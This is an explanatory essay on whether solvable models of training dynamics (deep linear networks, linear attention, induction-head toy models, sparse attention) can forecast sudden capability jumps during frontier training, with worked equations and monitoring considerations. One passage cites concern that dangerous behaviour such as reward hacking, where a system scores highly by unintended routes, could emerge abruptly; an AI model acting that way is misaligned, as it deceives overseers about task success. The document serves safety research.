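# Can solvable models of training dynamics warn developers of sudden capability gains in frontier training runs?

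## What is a capability jump, and what would a warning be for?

A capability jump is a rise from near failure to near success on some task within a small fraction of a neural network's training. Language models go through at least one well-documented jump early in training, when they learn to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. The developer of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of current capability, usually trains at that scale only once and so has no earlier run of the same size to consult. A theory that could predict jumps would give the developer time to act. Such a theory might come from certain simplified networks whose training equations researchers can solve on paper. In these solutions, the error stays flat for long stretches between sudden drops. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about a frontier run from these solutions.

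### A training run and its records

A language model is a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, start out random and change during training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes any such system by its architecture (the form of the network), data, task and learning rule. For a language model, the data are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the task is to predict each token from the ones before it.

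The loss measures how badly the predictions go. If the network gives the correct next token a probability $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, in units that researchers call nats: 0.69 when $p$ is one half, 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. In its simplest form the learning rule is gradient descent,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the average loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. One application of the rule is a step. A frontier run takes an enormous number of them, over trillions of tokens. A number called the seed fixes the random initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with the same recipe and different seeds can take different courses.

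The two relevant records of a run are the loss curve, which plots average loss against steps or tokens, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights that researchers can load and test later. Pythia, an open family of models that many researchers use to study training, has 154 checkpoints per run. The first is from before training begins, followed by one at each power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000 (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*).

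Most jumps are hard to see in the loss curve because it is an average over all tokens. Suppose a skill affects one token in ten thousand, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average falls by 0.0003 nats, which nobody would notice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a model of learning in which a network acquires many separate skills, each abruptly. Some skills are needed more often than others, so the network learns them at different times, and the many small drops in loss add up to what looks like a smooth curve. A flat or smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence against abrupt learning.

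### Attention heads and the induction head

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every position in the text, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. An untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly, but training often gives it a recognisable pattern, such as always attending to the previous token.

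In-context learning is a model's use of examples or patterns in the prompt to answer, with no change to its weights. Its simplest form is copying. An induction head does this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. In the text A B C D A, where each letter is a token, it predicts that B comes next. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared side by side in the training data, so the head is applying a general algorithm rather than looking up common phrases.

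The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of B now records that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A matches on this information, attends to B, and raises the probability of B as the next token. A standard one-layer transformer cannot compose two heads this way, so it never forms the circuit.

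*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed the circuit through the training of 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters (individual weights). It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stayed there for the rest of the run, in small and large models alike. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the way through training.

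Unusually, this jump was big enough to show in the loss curve, as a small bump where the loss briefly fell faster. It also affected predictions of individual tokens. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had passed through the window were much better at completing "Dursleys" on its later appearances, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always come before "Dursley".

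The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong for small models. When Olsson and colleagues deleted induction heads from small trained models, most of the in-context learning disappeared. They also altered the architecture so that one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then acquired the ability they had lacked, and deeper models acquired it sooner. For the large models, the evidence is a coarse correlation in time. The team had about 15 snapshots of each model, with the step count doubling from one to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so it contained about one snapshot. This is enough to show that a change happened within the window, but not how abrupt it was.

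Induction also appears early in newer models, though not in exactly the same window. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that it appears at about 6 billion tokens in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 10 billion in OLMo 1B, another open model. It also found that the heads responsible change during training, and that some of the strongest early induction heads had lost nearly all of that role by the end. A monitor that tracked only one such head would stop detecting a capability the model still had.

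Copying a repeated phrase is harmless, but Olsson and colleagues thought the jump mattered for safety because if capabilities can form abruptly, "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly" as well. One example they gave was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend. Barez and colleagues argued that when a small amount of further training can produce a new ability, a clean test on one checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model.

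*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports another case besides induction. The team trained versions of BERT, an older kind of model that fills in missing words. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, in two stages. First, attention heads suddenly began to link words to their grammatical partners, such as a verb to its object. Only then did accuracy on a test of difficult grammar begin to rise. When the team suppressed the attention pattern during training, the grammatical abilities suffered. The pattern is a precursor, an internal structure that forms before the capability it helps to produce. The idea of a warning is plausible only because a monitor could detect precursors while the behaviour is still absent.

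### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who call AI progress sudden may be comparing different points in one training run, models of different sizes, or successive generations of products. The examples so far are all of the first kind.

Comparison across model sizes became prominent with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Each point in its graphs is a separate model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that on one benchmark from this period, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 percent, one with 13 billion scored 8 percent and one with 175 billion scored 80 percent.

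Part of that steepness can come from the scoring. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time passes about 11 percent of the time, and one at 95 percent passes about 60 percent. A gradual improvement then looks like a jump. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities were artefacts of this sort. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some cases but not in general, because sharp changes also appear within single runs on continuous measures. Chen and colleagues checked whether scoring explained the breaks in their grammar result, and the breaks remained.

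Sudden gains across model sizes may partly result from sudden gains within training runs. Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds for each, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, at a step that depended on the seed. In some of the smaller models it never rose. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and for the repetition task all ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes. If only the final checkpoints were tested, most of the small models would not have jumped and the large ones would have, so a graph of performance against size would show a sharp rise.

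Most news coverage uses "jump" to mean a difference between one generation of models and the next. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, is around seven months ahead of the trend on an index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and the institute could not tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster pace, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Such jumps can matter a great deal, but they have little bearing on training dynamics, because two generations may differ in size, data and method at once, and either could have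 gained its abilities gradually.

The categories blur, because a notable gain can appear between two checkpoints of what the public knows as one model. The same institute, AISI, later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks that a model must break into. The checkpoint completed one of them, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where no model had succeeded before. Two test dates cannot show whether the ability arrived suddenly or gradually. A warning during training concerns what happens between such dates, within one run.

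### Solving a model and fitting a curve

Physicists learned a great deal about atoms from hydrogen, which is simple enough to calculate exactly. Solvable models play that part in the study of training: each is a network and a task simple enough that its course of training can be written as a formula or a few equations. The standard example is the deep linear network, which Simon and colleagues write as

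$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1 x,$$

a chain of matrices with none of the nonlinear operations that give ordinary networks their power. Its output is a linear function of its input, yet the weights multiply one another, so training is not linear at all. Under suitable assumptions about the data and the initial weights, the equations separate into independent pieces with exact solutions, and the network learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the next. The mathematics of those solutions yields the plateaus and drops.

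A fitted curve starts from measured results. Researchers train many models, plot the results and look for a simple rule that fits them. The best-known rules of this kind are scaling laws, which relate a model's final loss to its size, its data and the computation used to train it. They work well, but nobody can yet reliably derive their exponents from first principles. Simon and colleagues call curve fitting "top-down" and derivation from first principles "bottom-up". They note that physics has often moved from top-down to bottom-up, finding regularities such as Kepler's laws before anyone could explain them.

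Fitted rules and solvable models have different weaknesses as sources of warnings for developers. A fitted rule needs past examples of the event, which do not exist for a capability that no model has shown before, and the fit gives no reason to trust the rule outside the conditions that produced it. Solving a model shows why the jump occurs and how its timing should shift with the learning rate or the initial weights, but only for a network that no one would deploy. Extending the result to a transformer with hundreds of billions of weights is an inference that needs its own evidence.

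### What a developer could do with a warning

The cheapest response is to save a checkpoint and run the relevant tests on it without waiting for the next scheduled round. A developer could also tighten security, since the theft of a checkpoint with a dangerous capability is dangerous whether or not the company meant to release the model. The most expensive response is to slow down or stop the run, perhaps to change the data before continuing. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, makes the general case for acting during training and likens the analysis of a finished model to an autopsy.

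These responses need different kinds of warning. An extra evaluation costs little, so a developer can tolerate many false alarms and needs only a short lead time between the warning and the jump. Better security can take much longer to arrange. Halting a frontier run on a false alarm wastes time on very expensive hardware and makes the developer slower to halt a run again. False alarms matter less in some other forecasting problems. Stella Biderman and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues review, tried to forecast which passages a model would memorise. They reasoned that a forecaster should worry mainly about misses, because a missed passage means a finished model that leaks it, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

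A useful warning therefore has to include the capability, the time and the degree of certainty. If developers don't know which capability to expect, they don't know which test to run, so a warning that "something in the network is reorganising" might be true but useless. They also need the time to choose between testing tonight and moving the weights to a more secure system next month.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) says that proposals most often leave out certainty, and calls such signals "weather lore, not weather forecasting". Certainty involves two separate measurements. First, if a method gives date ranges at 90 percent confidence, about nine in ten of the jumps should fall inside them. Second, the method needs a known false-alarm rate, which requires testing it on runs where the capability never arrives. Howe produced such runs deliberately, for instance by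 removing from the data whatever would teach the skill. Success on runs that all end in a jump proves little, because a method that always predicted a jump would do as well.

The warning must also come before the jump. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for precursors is retrospective. Researchers took a finished model, worked out which structure mattered, and then searched the saved checkpoints to see when it had formed. A developer can't do this in the middle of a frontier run because the model isn't finished.

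## How can an equation produce a plateau and then a jump?

The equations of a solvable model give the whole course of training in advance, so researchers don't need a finished network to work out which weights mattered. The smallest example with a plateau has two weights. The network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the right answer is the input itself, so training should bring the product $ab$ to 1. If the loss is the squared error, gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $b(1-ab)$ and $b$ in proportion to $a(1-ab)$. When both weights start at 0.01, they hardly move, because the speed of each depends on the size of the other. They speed up as they grow, and stop only when $ab$ is close to 1. The output stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

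A network with a single weight $c$ has no plateau, because its weight changes at a rate proportional to $1-c$, which is largest at the start.

The point $a=b=0$ is a saddle point: the gradient vanishes there, but the loss can still fall if both weights grow together. Training that starts nearby is slow, and the time it takes to leave is called the escape time. Theorists usually calculate it by replacing gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for very small steps, which turns training into a differential equation. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this for an attention layer that learns in context and found that it contains the same product of two small factors.

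### Finding a rule in the prompt

The task is in-context linear regression. Each training sequence has its own hidden rule, a random list $w$ of $D$ numbers. The sequence contains $N$ worked examples, each pairing an input $x_n$, also a list of $D$ numbers, with its answer $y_n = w \cdot x_n$. It ends with a query $x_q$, for which the network must produce $w \cdot x_q$. With $D=1$, a prompt might pair 2 with 6 and 5 with 15. The rule is to multiply by 3, so the answer for a query of 4 is 12. Because the rule changes between sequences, the network can't do well by memorising one and has to work it out from the prompt.

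An ordinary attention head has query and key matrices, which together determine how strongly one position attends to another, and a value matrix, which determines what information the first position takes from the second. The softmax function turns the raw strengths into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, but it is still a nonlinear function of the prompt because it multiplies parts of the prompt together.

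Zhang's team began with a common simplification, which is to merge the key and query matrices of each head into one matrix $U_i$. If the value weight of head $i$ is the single number $v_i$, the network's prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,\beta^\top U_i\,x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n .$$

The vector $\beta$ summarises the worked examples. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, $\beta$ equals $w$ on average, so a network could do nearly all of the task by taking the product of $\beta$ and $x_q$. To do so, it needs suitable values of $v_i$ and $U_i$, which are multiplied together in the formula.

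The whole layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network. The network's input $z$ lists all $D^2$ products of an entry of $\beta$ with an entry of $x_q$. The rows of its first layer $W_1$ are the flattened matrices $U_i$, and the entries of its second layer $w_2$ are the numbers $v_i$. The prediction is then $w_2^\top W_1 z$. This identity is exact, so it holds at every step of training and for any optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Results that Andrew Saxe and colleagues derived for deep linear networks in 2014 therefore apply to this attention layer.

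Gradient flow has only two sets of fixed points here, meaning places where training would stay for ever. In one, both layers are zero and the network answers zero to every query. This is the saddle. In the other, the product $w_2^\top W_1$ has its best possible value and the loss is at its minimum. A run with small initial weights starts beside the saddle and has nowhere to settle except the minimum, so there is one plateau and one drop. The escape time is approximately

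$$t_{\text{escape}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Lambda^2 \rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\Lambda^2$, and $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial size of each layer. The unit of time $\tau$ corresponds to $1/(2\eta)$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. The logarithm is there because the weights grow exponentially near the saddle, so each tenfold increase takes the same time.

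For white inputs, which are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, Zhang and colleagues could solve for the entire run. The prediction at time $t$ is $\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, with

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}}{\left(1+\frac{1+D}{N}\right)\left(e^{2\sqrt{D}\,t/\tau}-1\right)+\frac{\sqrt{D}}{w_{\text{init}}^2}} .$$

All of the network's ability to learn in context is in the one number $\sigma$, which starts near 0 and ends near 1. The formula comes from an equation for $s$, the squared size of the second layer:

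$$\tau\,\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\left(\sqrt{D} - \alpha s\right), \qquad \alpha = 1+\frac{1+D}{N}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{s}{\sqrt D}.$$

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use to model the growth of a population with limited food. Here $s$ grows exponentially while it is small and stops growing when it reaches $\sqrt D/\alpha$.

### The same jump, later

Take $D=4$ and $N=31$, the sizes in several of the team's simulations, with white inputs and $w_{\text{init}} = 0.01$. Then $2\sqrt D = 4$, $\alpha = 36/31 \approx 1.161$, and $\sqrt{D}/w_{\text{init}}^2 = 20{,}000$, so

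$$\sigma(t) = \frac{e^{4t/\tau}}{1.161\left(e^{4t/\tau}-1\right)+20{,}000}.$$

At first the 20,000 is much larger than the other terms, so $\sigma$ is practically zero. Later the exponentials dominate and $\sigma$ approaches $1/1.161 = 0.86$. It stays below 1 because 31 examples give only a noisy estimate of the rule, and the best prediction shrinks a noisy estimate a little. $\sigma$ reaches half its final value when $e^{4t/\tau}$ is about 17,200, at $t = 2.44\tau$.

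If the initial weights are ten times smaller, the 20,000 becomes 2,000,000 and the half-way point moves to $3.59\tau$. The rise from 10 to 90 percent of the final output still takes $\frac{2\ln 9}{4}\tau = 1.10\tau$. With a learning rate of 0.001, $\tau$ is 500 steps, so the half-way point falls near step 1,220 for the larger weights and step 1,795 for the smaller ones, and the rise takes about 550 steps for both. The short formula for the escape time gives $2.30\tau$ and $3.45\tau$, which is a little early but good enough for most purposes.

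How sudden the jump looks therefore depends on how much of the run the graph shows. With initial weights of $10^{-6}$, the half-way point would come at $7.0\tau$, and the same $1.1\tau$ rise would look much more sudden on a graph of the whole run.

### Growth below the surface

If both layers start tiny, they stay almost exactly the same size throughout training, because gradient flow conserves the difference between their squared sizes, and that difference is tiny at the start. The output is the product of the layers, so each layer's size grows as the square root of the output. When the output is at 1 percent of its final value, each layer is at 10 percent of its final size.

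The loss in this model is $D(1 - 2\sigma + \alpha\sigma^2)$, which falls from 4 to 0.56. For $w_{\text{init}} = 0.01$ the formulas give:

| Time (in units of τ) | Layer size, % of final | Output, % of final | Fall in loss, % complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 2.0 | 38 | 15 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 75 | 56 | 81 |
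| 3.0 | 95 | 90 | 99 |

By the time the loss has completed 1 percent of its fall, at $1.12\tau$, each layer has grown ninefold. With the smaller initial weights, it has grown 93-fold by the same point in the fall. On a logarithmic scale, the layer's size climbs in a straight line from the first step, so two checkpoints anywhere on the plateau are enough to measure the slope. If extended, the line reaches the layer's final size, 1.31, at $2.44\tau$, which is exactly the halfway point of the jump.

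The weights also change direction early. In the team's simulations, the rows of the first layer were still very small during the plateau, but they turned to line up with the correlation between the correct answer and the features $z$.

This is close to the best case for warnings, and it depends on knowing in advance which weights to measure and how large they will finally be. Choosing the weights is trivial here because every weight in the network serves the one task. Without their final size, the straight line shows that something is growing and how fast, but not when the growth will start to matter.

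### A staircase of plateaus

Real transformers keep the key and query matrices separate. Zhang's team analysed this case too, mainly in a version where each head has one key vector $k_i$ and one query vector $q_i$. Each head then contributes $v_i\,\beta^\top k_i\,q_i^\top x_q$, a product of three trained factors, and the loss falls in several drops separated by plateaus instead of a single drop.

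The steps correspond to the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$, which are the directions along which the inputs vary independently. Each eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. Each subset of the $D$ eigenvectors gives a fixed point at which the network has learned only those directions, so there are 16 fixed points when $D=4$. A training run that starts from small weights visits only five of them, starting with the empty subset and adding one eigenvector at a time in order of variance. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics because all but the last of the five are saddles.

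The example in the paper has eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With $N=31$, the paper's formula gives loss plateaus at 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. Simulated runs from six random initialisations levelled off at the predicted values. For very long prompts, each drop in loss would equal the eigenvalue of the direction just learned, so the loss would fall from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and then 0.

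On each plateau the network performs principal component regression. After the first drop it uses only the direction in which the query varies most. After the second it uses two directions, and so on until it uses all of them, which amounts to ordinary least-squares regression. So the network on an intermediate plateau has a working but cruder form of the final ability, which a test with a strict pass mark might miss completely.

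Each drop is the work of a single head. Its three factors grow, its key and query line up with the next eigenvector, and the other heads barely change. (With merged matrices all the heads learn the same thing and differ only in scale.) During a plateau and the drop after it, the head's value weight $v$ obeys

$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - \lambda^3\left(1+\frac{1+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}\right)v^5,$$

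where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue in question and $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. While $v$ is small only the first term counts. It contains $v^2$ where the earlier equation had a first power, and this changes the character of the plateau. The escape time becomes $\tau/(\lambda^2 v(0))$, so initial weights ten times smaller make the plateau ten times longer, where before they only added a fixed amount.

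The jump also becomes harder to predict. If $T$ is the length of the plateau, the weight grows as $v(0)/(1 - t/T)$. It has doubled halfway through the plateau and grown tenfold at 90 percent. Someone who measured the early growth and assumed it was exponential would expect the jump far too late. For a hundredfold increase, the predicted time would be about 4.6 times the actual time.

Later drops are also less predictable than early ones. Their timing depends on how large the unused heads are when the previous stage ends, and in the simulations the spread between random initialisations grew with each drop. When two directions have the same variance, only the random initial weights determine how long the plateau between them lasts, and some runs have no plateau there.

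The number of steps also depends on the model's architecture, not just the task. In practice, a head has several key-query pairs that share a value weight. Once that weight has grown, the remaining pairs get larger gradients and grow quickly. Using the same data each time, with inputs that had eight directions, Zhang's team saw eight plateaus with one pair per head, four clear plateaus with two pairs, and two clear plateaus with four pairs.

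When the team restored the softmax, the merged version still had one drop and the separate version several, though the plateaus became periods of slower progress. The size of the initial weights mattered more. Larger weights shortened every plateau, and at the largest settings the plateaus disappeared and the loss decayed from the start. Zhang and colleagues note that practical initialisations often lie between these extremes and produce loss curves that look like a mixture of the two.

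The staircase also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analysed a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that rescales each matrix update so that weak directions move as fast as strong ones. With simplified Muon, deep linear networks no longer learned one component at a time, and linear attention no longer learned one head at a time. This matters in practice because some developers train large language models with Muon.

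### Nested steps in an induction head

Linear attention has no induction heads, but the small network studied in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) does form one. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Its prompt contains eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then a target item of the same class as one of the eight. The network must give the matching item's label.

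Accuracy went through a slow phase and then an abrupt one. In the slow phase the network learned to pick one of the labels in the prompt at random, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then it jumped to nearly perfect performance. Reddy followed four progress measures, which are internal or behavioural quantities that might move before the jump:

- the attention that each label pays to the item just before it, in the first layer
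- the attention that the target pays to the correct label, in the second layer
- the probability that the network's answer is any label in the prompt
- the total attention that the target pays to all the labels in the prompt

The two measures that describe the induction head, attention to the preceding item and attention to the correct label, moved only at the jump. The other two rose beforehand in all six seeds. But when Reddy built a stripped-down model and prevented the target from favouring labels in general, the jump still happened, so total attention to the labels was an early signal with no causal role.

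To explain the jump, Reddy reduced the induction head to two parameters and added a third for the classifier. Let $a_1$ be the strength of the first-layer link from a label to its item, $a_2$ the strength of the second-layer match between the target and that item, and $a_3$ how well the classifier's outputs line up with the labels. With eight labels in the prompt and 32 in all, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ln\!\left(1 + 7e^{-z} + 24e^{-z'}\right),$$

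$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+16}\,a_3, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+16}\,a_3, \qquad y = a_2\,\frac{e^{a_1}}{e^{a_1}+8}.$$

The 7 is the number of wrong labels in the prompt, and the 24 is the number of labels absent from it. At the start all three parameters are zero and the loss is $\ln 32 = 3.47$. Changing $a_2$ has no effect while $a_3$ is zero, and changing $a_1$ has none while $a_2$ is zero, so only $a_3$ can move at first, and it moves slowly. As $a_3$ grows, the term for the 24 absent labels shrinks, but $z$ stays at zero because $y$ is zero, so the loss cannot go below $\ln 8 = 2.08$. The growth of $a_3$ also gives $a_2$ a gradient, and the growth of $a_2$ then gives $a_1$ one. The loss then drops very steeply, because $y$ is in an exponent and the formula for $y$ has $a_1$ in another exponent. Reddy describes the parameters as three nested logits, where a logit is a number that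 goes into a softmax.

As in linear attention, the gradient of each factor of the solution depends on the other factors. But the initial point in Reddy's model is not a saddle, because $a_3$ can always improve, and the network spends the slow phase getting better at an easier task, guessing among the labels in the prompt. To test whether that phase was necessary, Reddy used prompts containing every possible label once, so that such guessing gained nothing and the initial point became a saddle. With two of the six seeds, the network still learned to use the prompt, and with the other four it drifted towards a poor solution.

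This is less encouraging for a developer than the straight line in the merged model. The most specific measures gave no warning, and the useful early sign was a modest partial skill from which a developer could not predict what would follow. Even that sign might be missing in a larger model. Reddy points out that weight tying, a common technique in which the input and output layers share weights, could align the classifier from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

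### Counting the small factors

Both accounts concern tiny attention networks. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the saddle calculation to ordinary deep networks with smooth nonlinear functions between the layers. They asked how long the first plateau lasts if the first $r$ layers have small initial weights of size $\varepsilon$ and the rest have normal ones. For a fixed task the answer depends on $r$ in a simple way:

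$$t_{\text{escape}} \sim \begin{cases} \text{constant} & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge 3.\end{cases}$$

The total number of layers affects only the constant factor in the plateau's length. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the plateau 1.5 times as long when two layers are small, 10 times when three are, and 100 times when four are. Zhang's team found the same laws for attention, with a logarithm for two factors and $1/v(0)$ for three. This suggests that the number of small factors multiplied together matters more than the kind of network.

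Rawal and DeWeese tested the formula by measuring the escape time at one value of $\varepsilon$ for each $r$ to fix the unknown constant, then predicting the times at other values of $\varepsilon$. The predictions were close, including on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and remained accurate under both ordinary and stochastic gradient descent.

The theorem covers only the first escape, and it requires the correct answer to have some direct correlation with the inputs. It does not apply, for example, when the inputs are two random signs and the answer is their product, because neither sign alone is correlated with the answer. The same is true of in-context regression, where the hidden rule is as often positive as negative, so no single number in the prompt is correlated with the answer on average. The calculation for linear attention works because attention first multiplies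 the inputs together.

A softmax transformer can have a sequence of saddles too. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text in which one token is common and the others are rare. The input and output weights grow first, while the attention weights stay frozen because their gradient vanishes at the start. The network then reaches a second saddle, where it predicts each token from its overall frequency, ignoring the prompt. From there, the loss can fall only through changes in the attention weights, which grow exponentially and at first concentrate on the common token. That concentration later weakens, and a new cycle begins. Small experiments on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, showed the predicted stages.

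Sharp changes may also have causes other than saddles. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Aaditya Singh and others in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement. They also say that the link between saddle-to-saddle dynamics and head specialisation is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

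*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) also uses linear attention and in-context regression, but it fixes the value matrix and trains only a single merged key-query matrix. The prediction is then linear in the trained weights, as in the network with the single weight $c$, and the weights relax exponentially towards their final values from the first step. Removing one trained factor therefore removes the saddle and the plateau, even with nearly the same task and the same kind of attention.

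Zhang's equations assume an endless supply of new sequences, whereas Bai and Huang solved the dynamics for a particular, finite training set. With 10 numbers per input and 100 examples per prompt, training on only 10 sequences brought the training loss close to zero while the loss on new sequences rose, because the network had memorised its data. With 100 sequences, the loss on new ones fell throughout training. The transition from memorising to generalising was sharp, but it appeared between runs with different amounts of data, and no single run went through it. The training loss fell quickly and smoothly in both cases, so it could not have been used to tell whether a network was memorising or generalising.

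### What goes into the equations

The plateau has roughly the same cause in every solution that has one. The ability needs several trained parts that work only in combination, and each part gets little or no gradient until the others have grown. This mechanism is not specific to regression, and it fits the two-head circuit behind induction in language models. It is a convincing explanation of why jumps can happen at all.

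Using these equations to predict when a jump will happen requires strong assumptions. The saddle calculations assume that the initial weights are small enough for the run to begin near a saddle. They also assume gradient flow, and the Muon result shows that this choice matters. The data come from one task whose statistics never change. Even a small departure from this complicates the equations. When Zhang's team let some of the sequences share a fixed rule, the network began to memorise that rule while it was also learning to use the prompt, and terms that had stayed at zero became nonzero. Researchers disagree about whether real training is close enough to these conditions.

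The hardest assumption to relax may be that the theorist knows the capability beforehand. Zhang's equations contain the statistics of in-context regression, and Reddy's loss has one parameter for each step of an algorithm that researchers had already found in trained networks. When the task is known, the theory can explain why learning it is abrupt and sometimes predict when it will happen. To use the theory on a capability that no model has yet shown, a developer would first have to guess which parts it needs and how they combine.

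## Can such equations say when the jump will come?

For one kind of skill, finding the relevant token in a long text, theorists can calculate the length of the plateau from properties of the task. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) chose this skill in *The emergence of sparse attention* because many known jumps, including induction, need an attention head to concentrate on a few tokens. An untrained head attends to all tokens about equally, so the relevant token at first has little influence on the prediction, and the head gets little gradient for favouring it.

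### One token among many

The team's input is a sequence of $T$ tokens, each a list of $d$ random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The right answer depends only on the last token: it is $W^* x_T$, where $W^*$ is a fixed matrix. The network has to learn where to look and what to do with what it finds. Its output is

$$y = W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t x_t ,$$

where the attention $\alpha_t$ comes from applying a softmax to $T$ trained scores, one for each position. This toy head attends by position alone and ignores the content of the tokens.

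All the irrelevant tokens play the same role, so their scores stay equal throughout training. If $W$ starts at zero, it grows only in the direction of $W^*$. The whole run therefore comes down to two numbers: $w$, the size of $W$ in that direction, and $\Delta a$, the lead of the last token's score over the others. The attention on the last token is $\alpha = 1/(1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta a})$, which starts at $1/T$ and ends near 1. Let $g=\sqrt d-\alpha w$ be the amount by which the output for the relevant token still falls short, and let $n=\frac{(1-\alpha)w}{T-1}$ stand for the noise from all the other tokens. Under gradient flow,

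$$\dot w = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\alpha\,g-(1-\alpha)\,n\Big),$$

$$\dot{\Delta a} = \frac{w}{d}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(g+n).$$

The right-hand side of the second equation is multiplied by $w$, so attention can't sharpen while $w$ is zero. During that time the network multiplies everything by zero, so where it attends has no effect on its output. The weights have a gradient at the start, but it is weak, $1/(T\sqrt d)$, because only $1/T$ of the attention falls on the right token. As $w$ grows, attention begins to sharpen, and sharper attention makes $w$ grow faster.

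This mutual dependence also appears in the earlier solvable models, but here the initial point is not quite a saddle, because $w$ can always improve a little. The formula for the plateau's length therefore contains $T$ and $d$ but no small initial weight.

To estimate the escape time, Zucchet's team replaced the equations with linear ones that hold near the start. With $\lambda = 1/(T\sqrt d)$, these are $\dot w = \lambda(1+\Delta a)$ and $\dot{\Delta a} = \lambda w$. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is then

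$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\!\left(\varepsilon T\sqrt d\right) \approx \frac{T\sqrt d}{2}\,\ln\!\left(2\varepsilon T\sqrt d\right).$$

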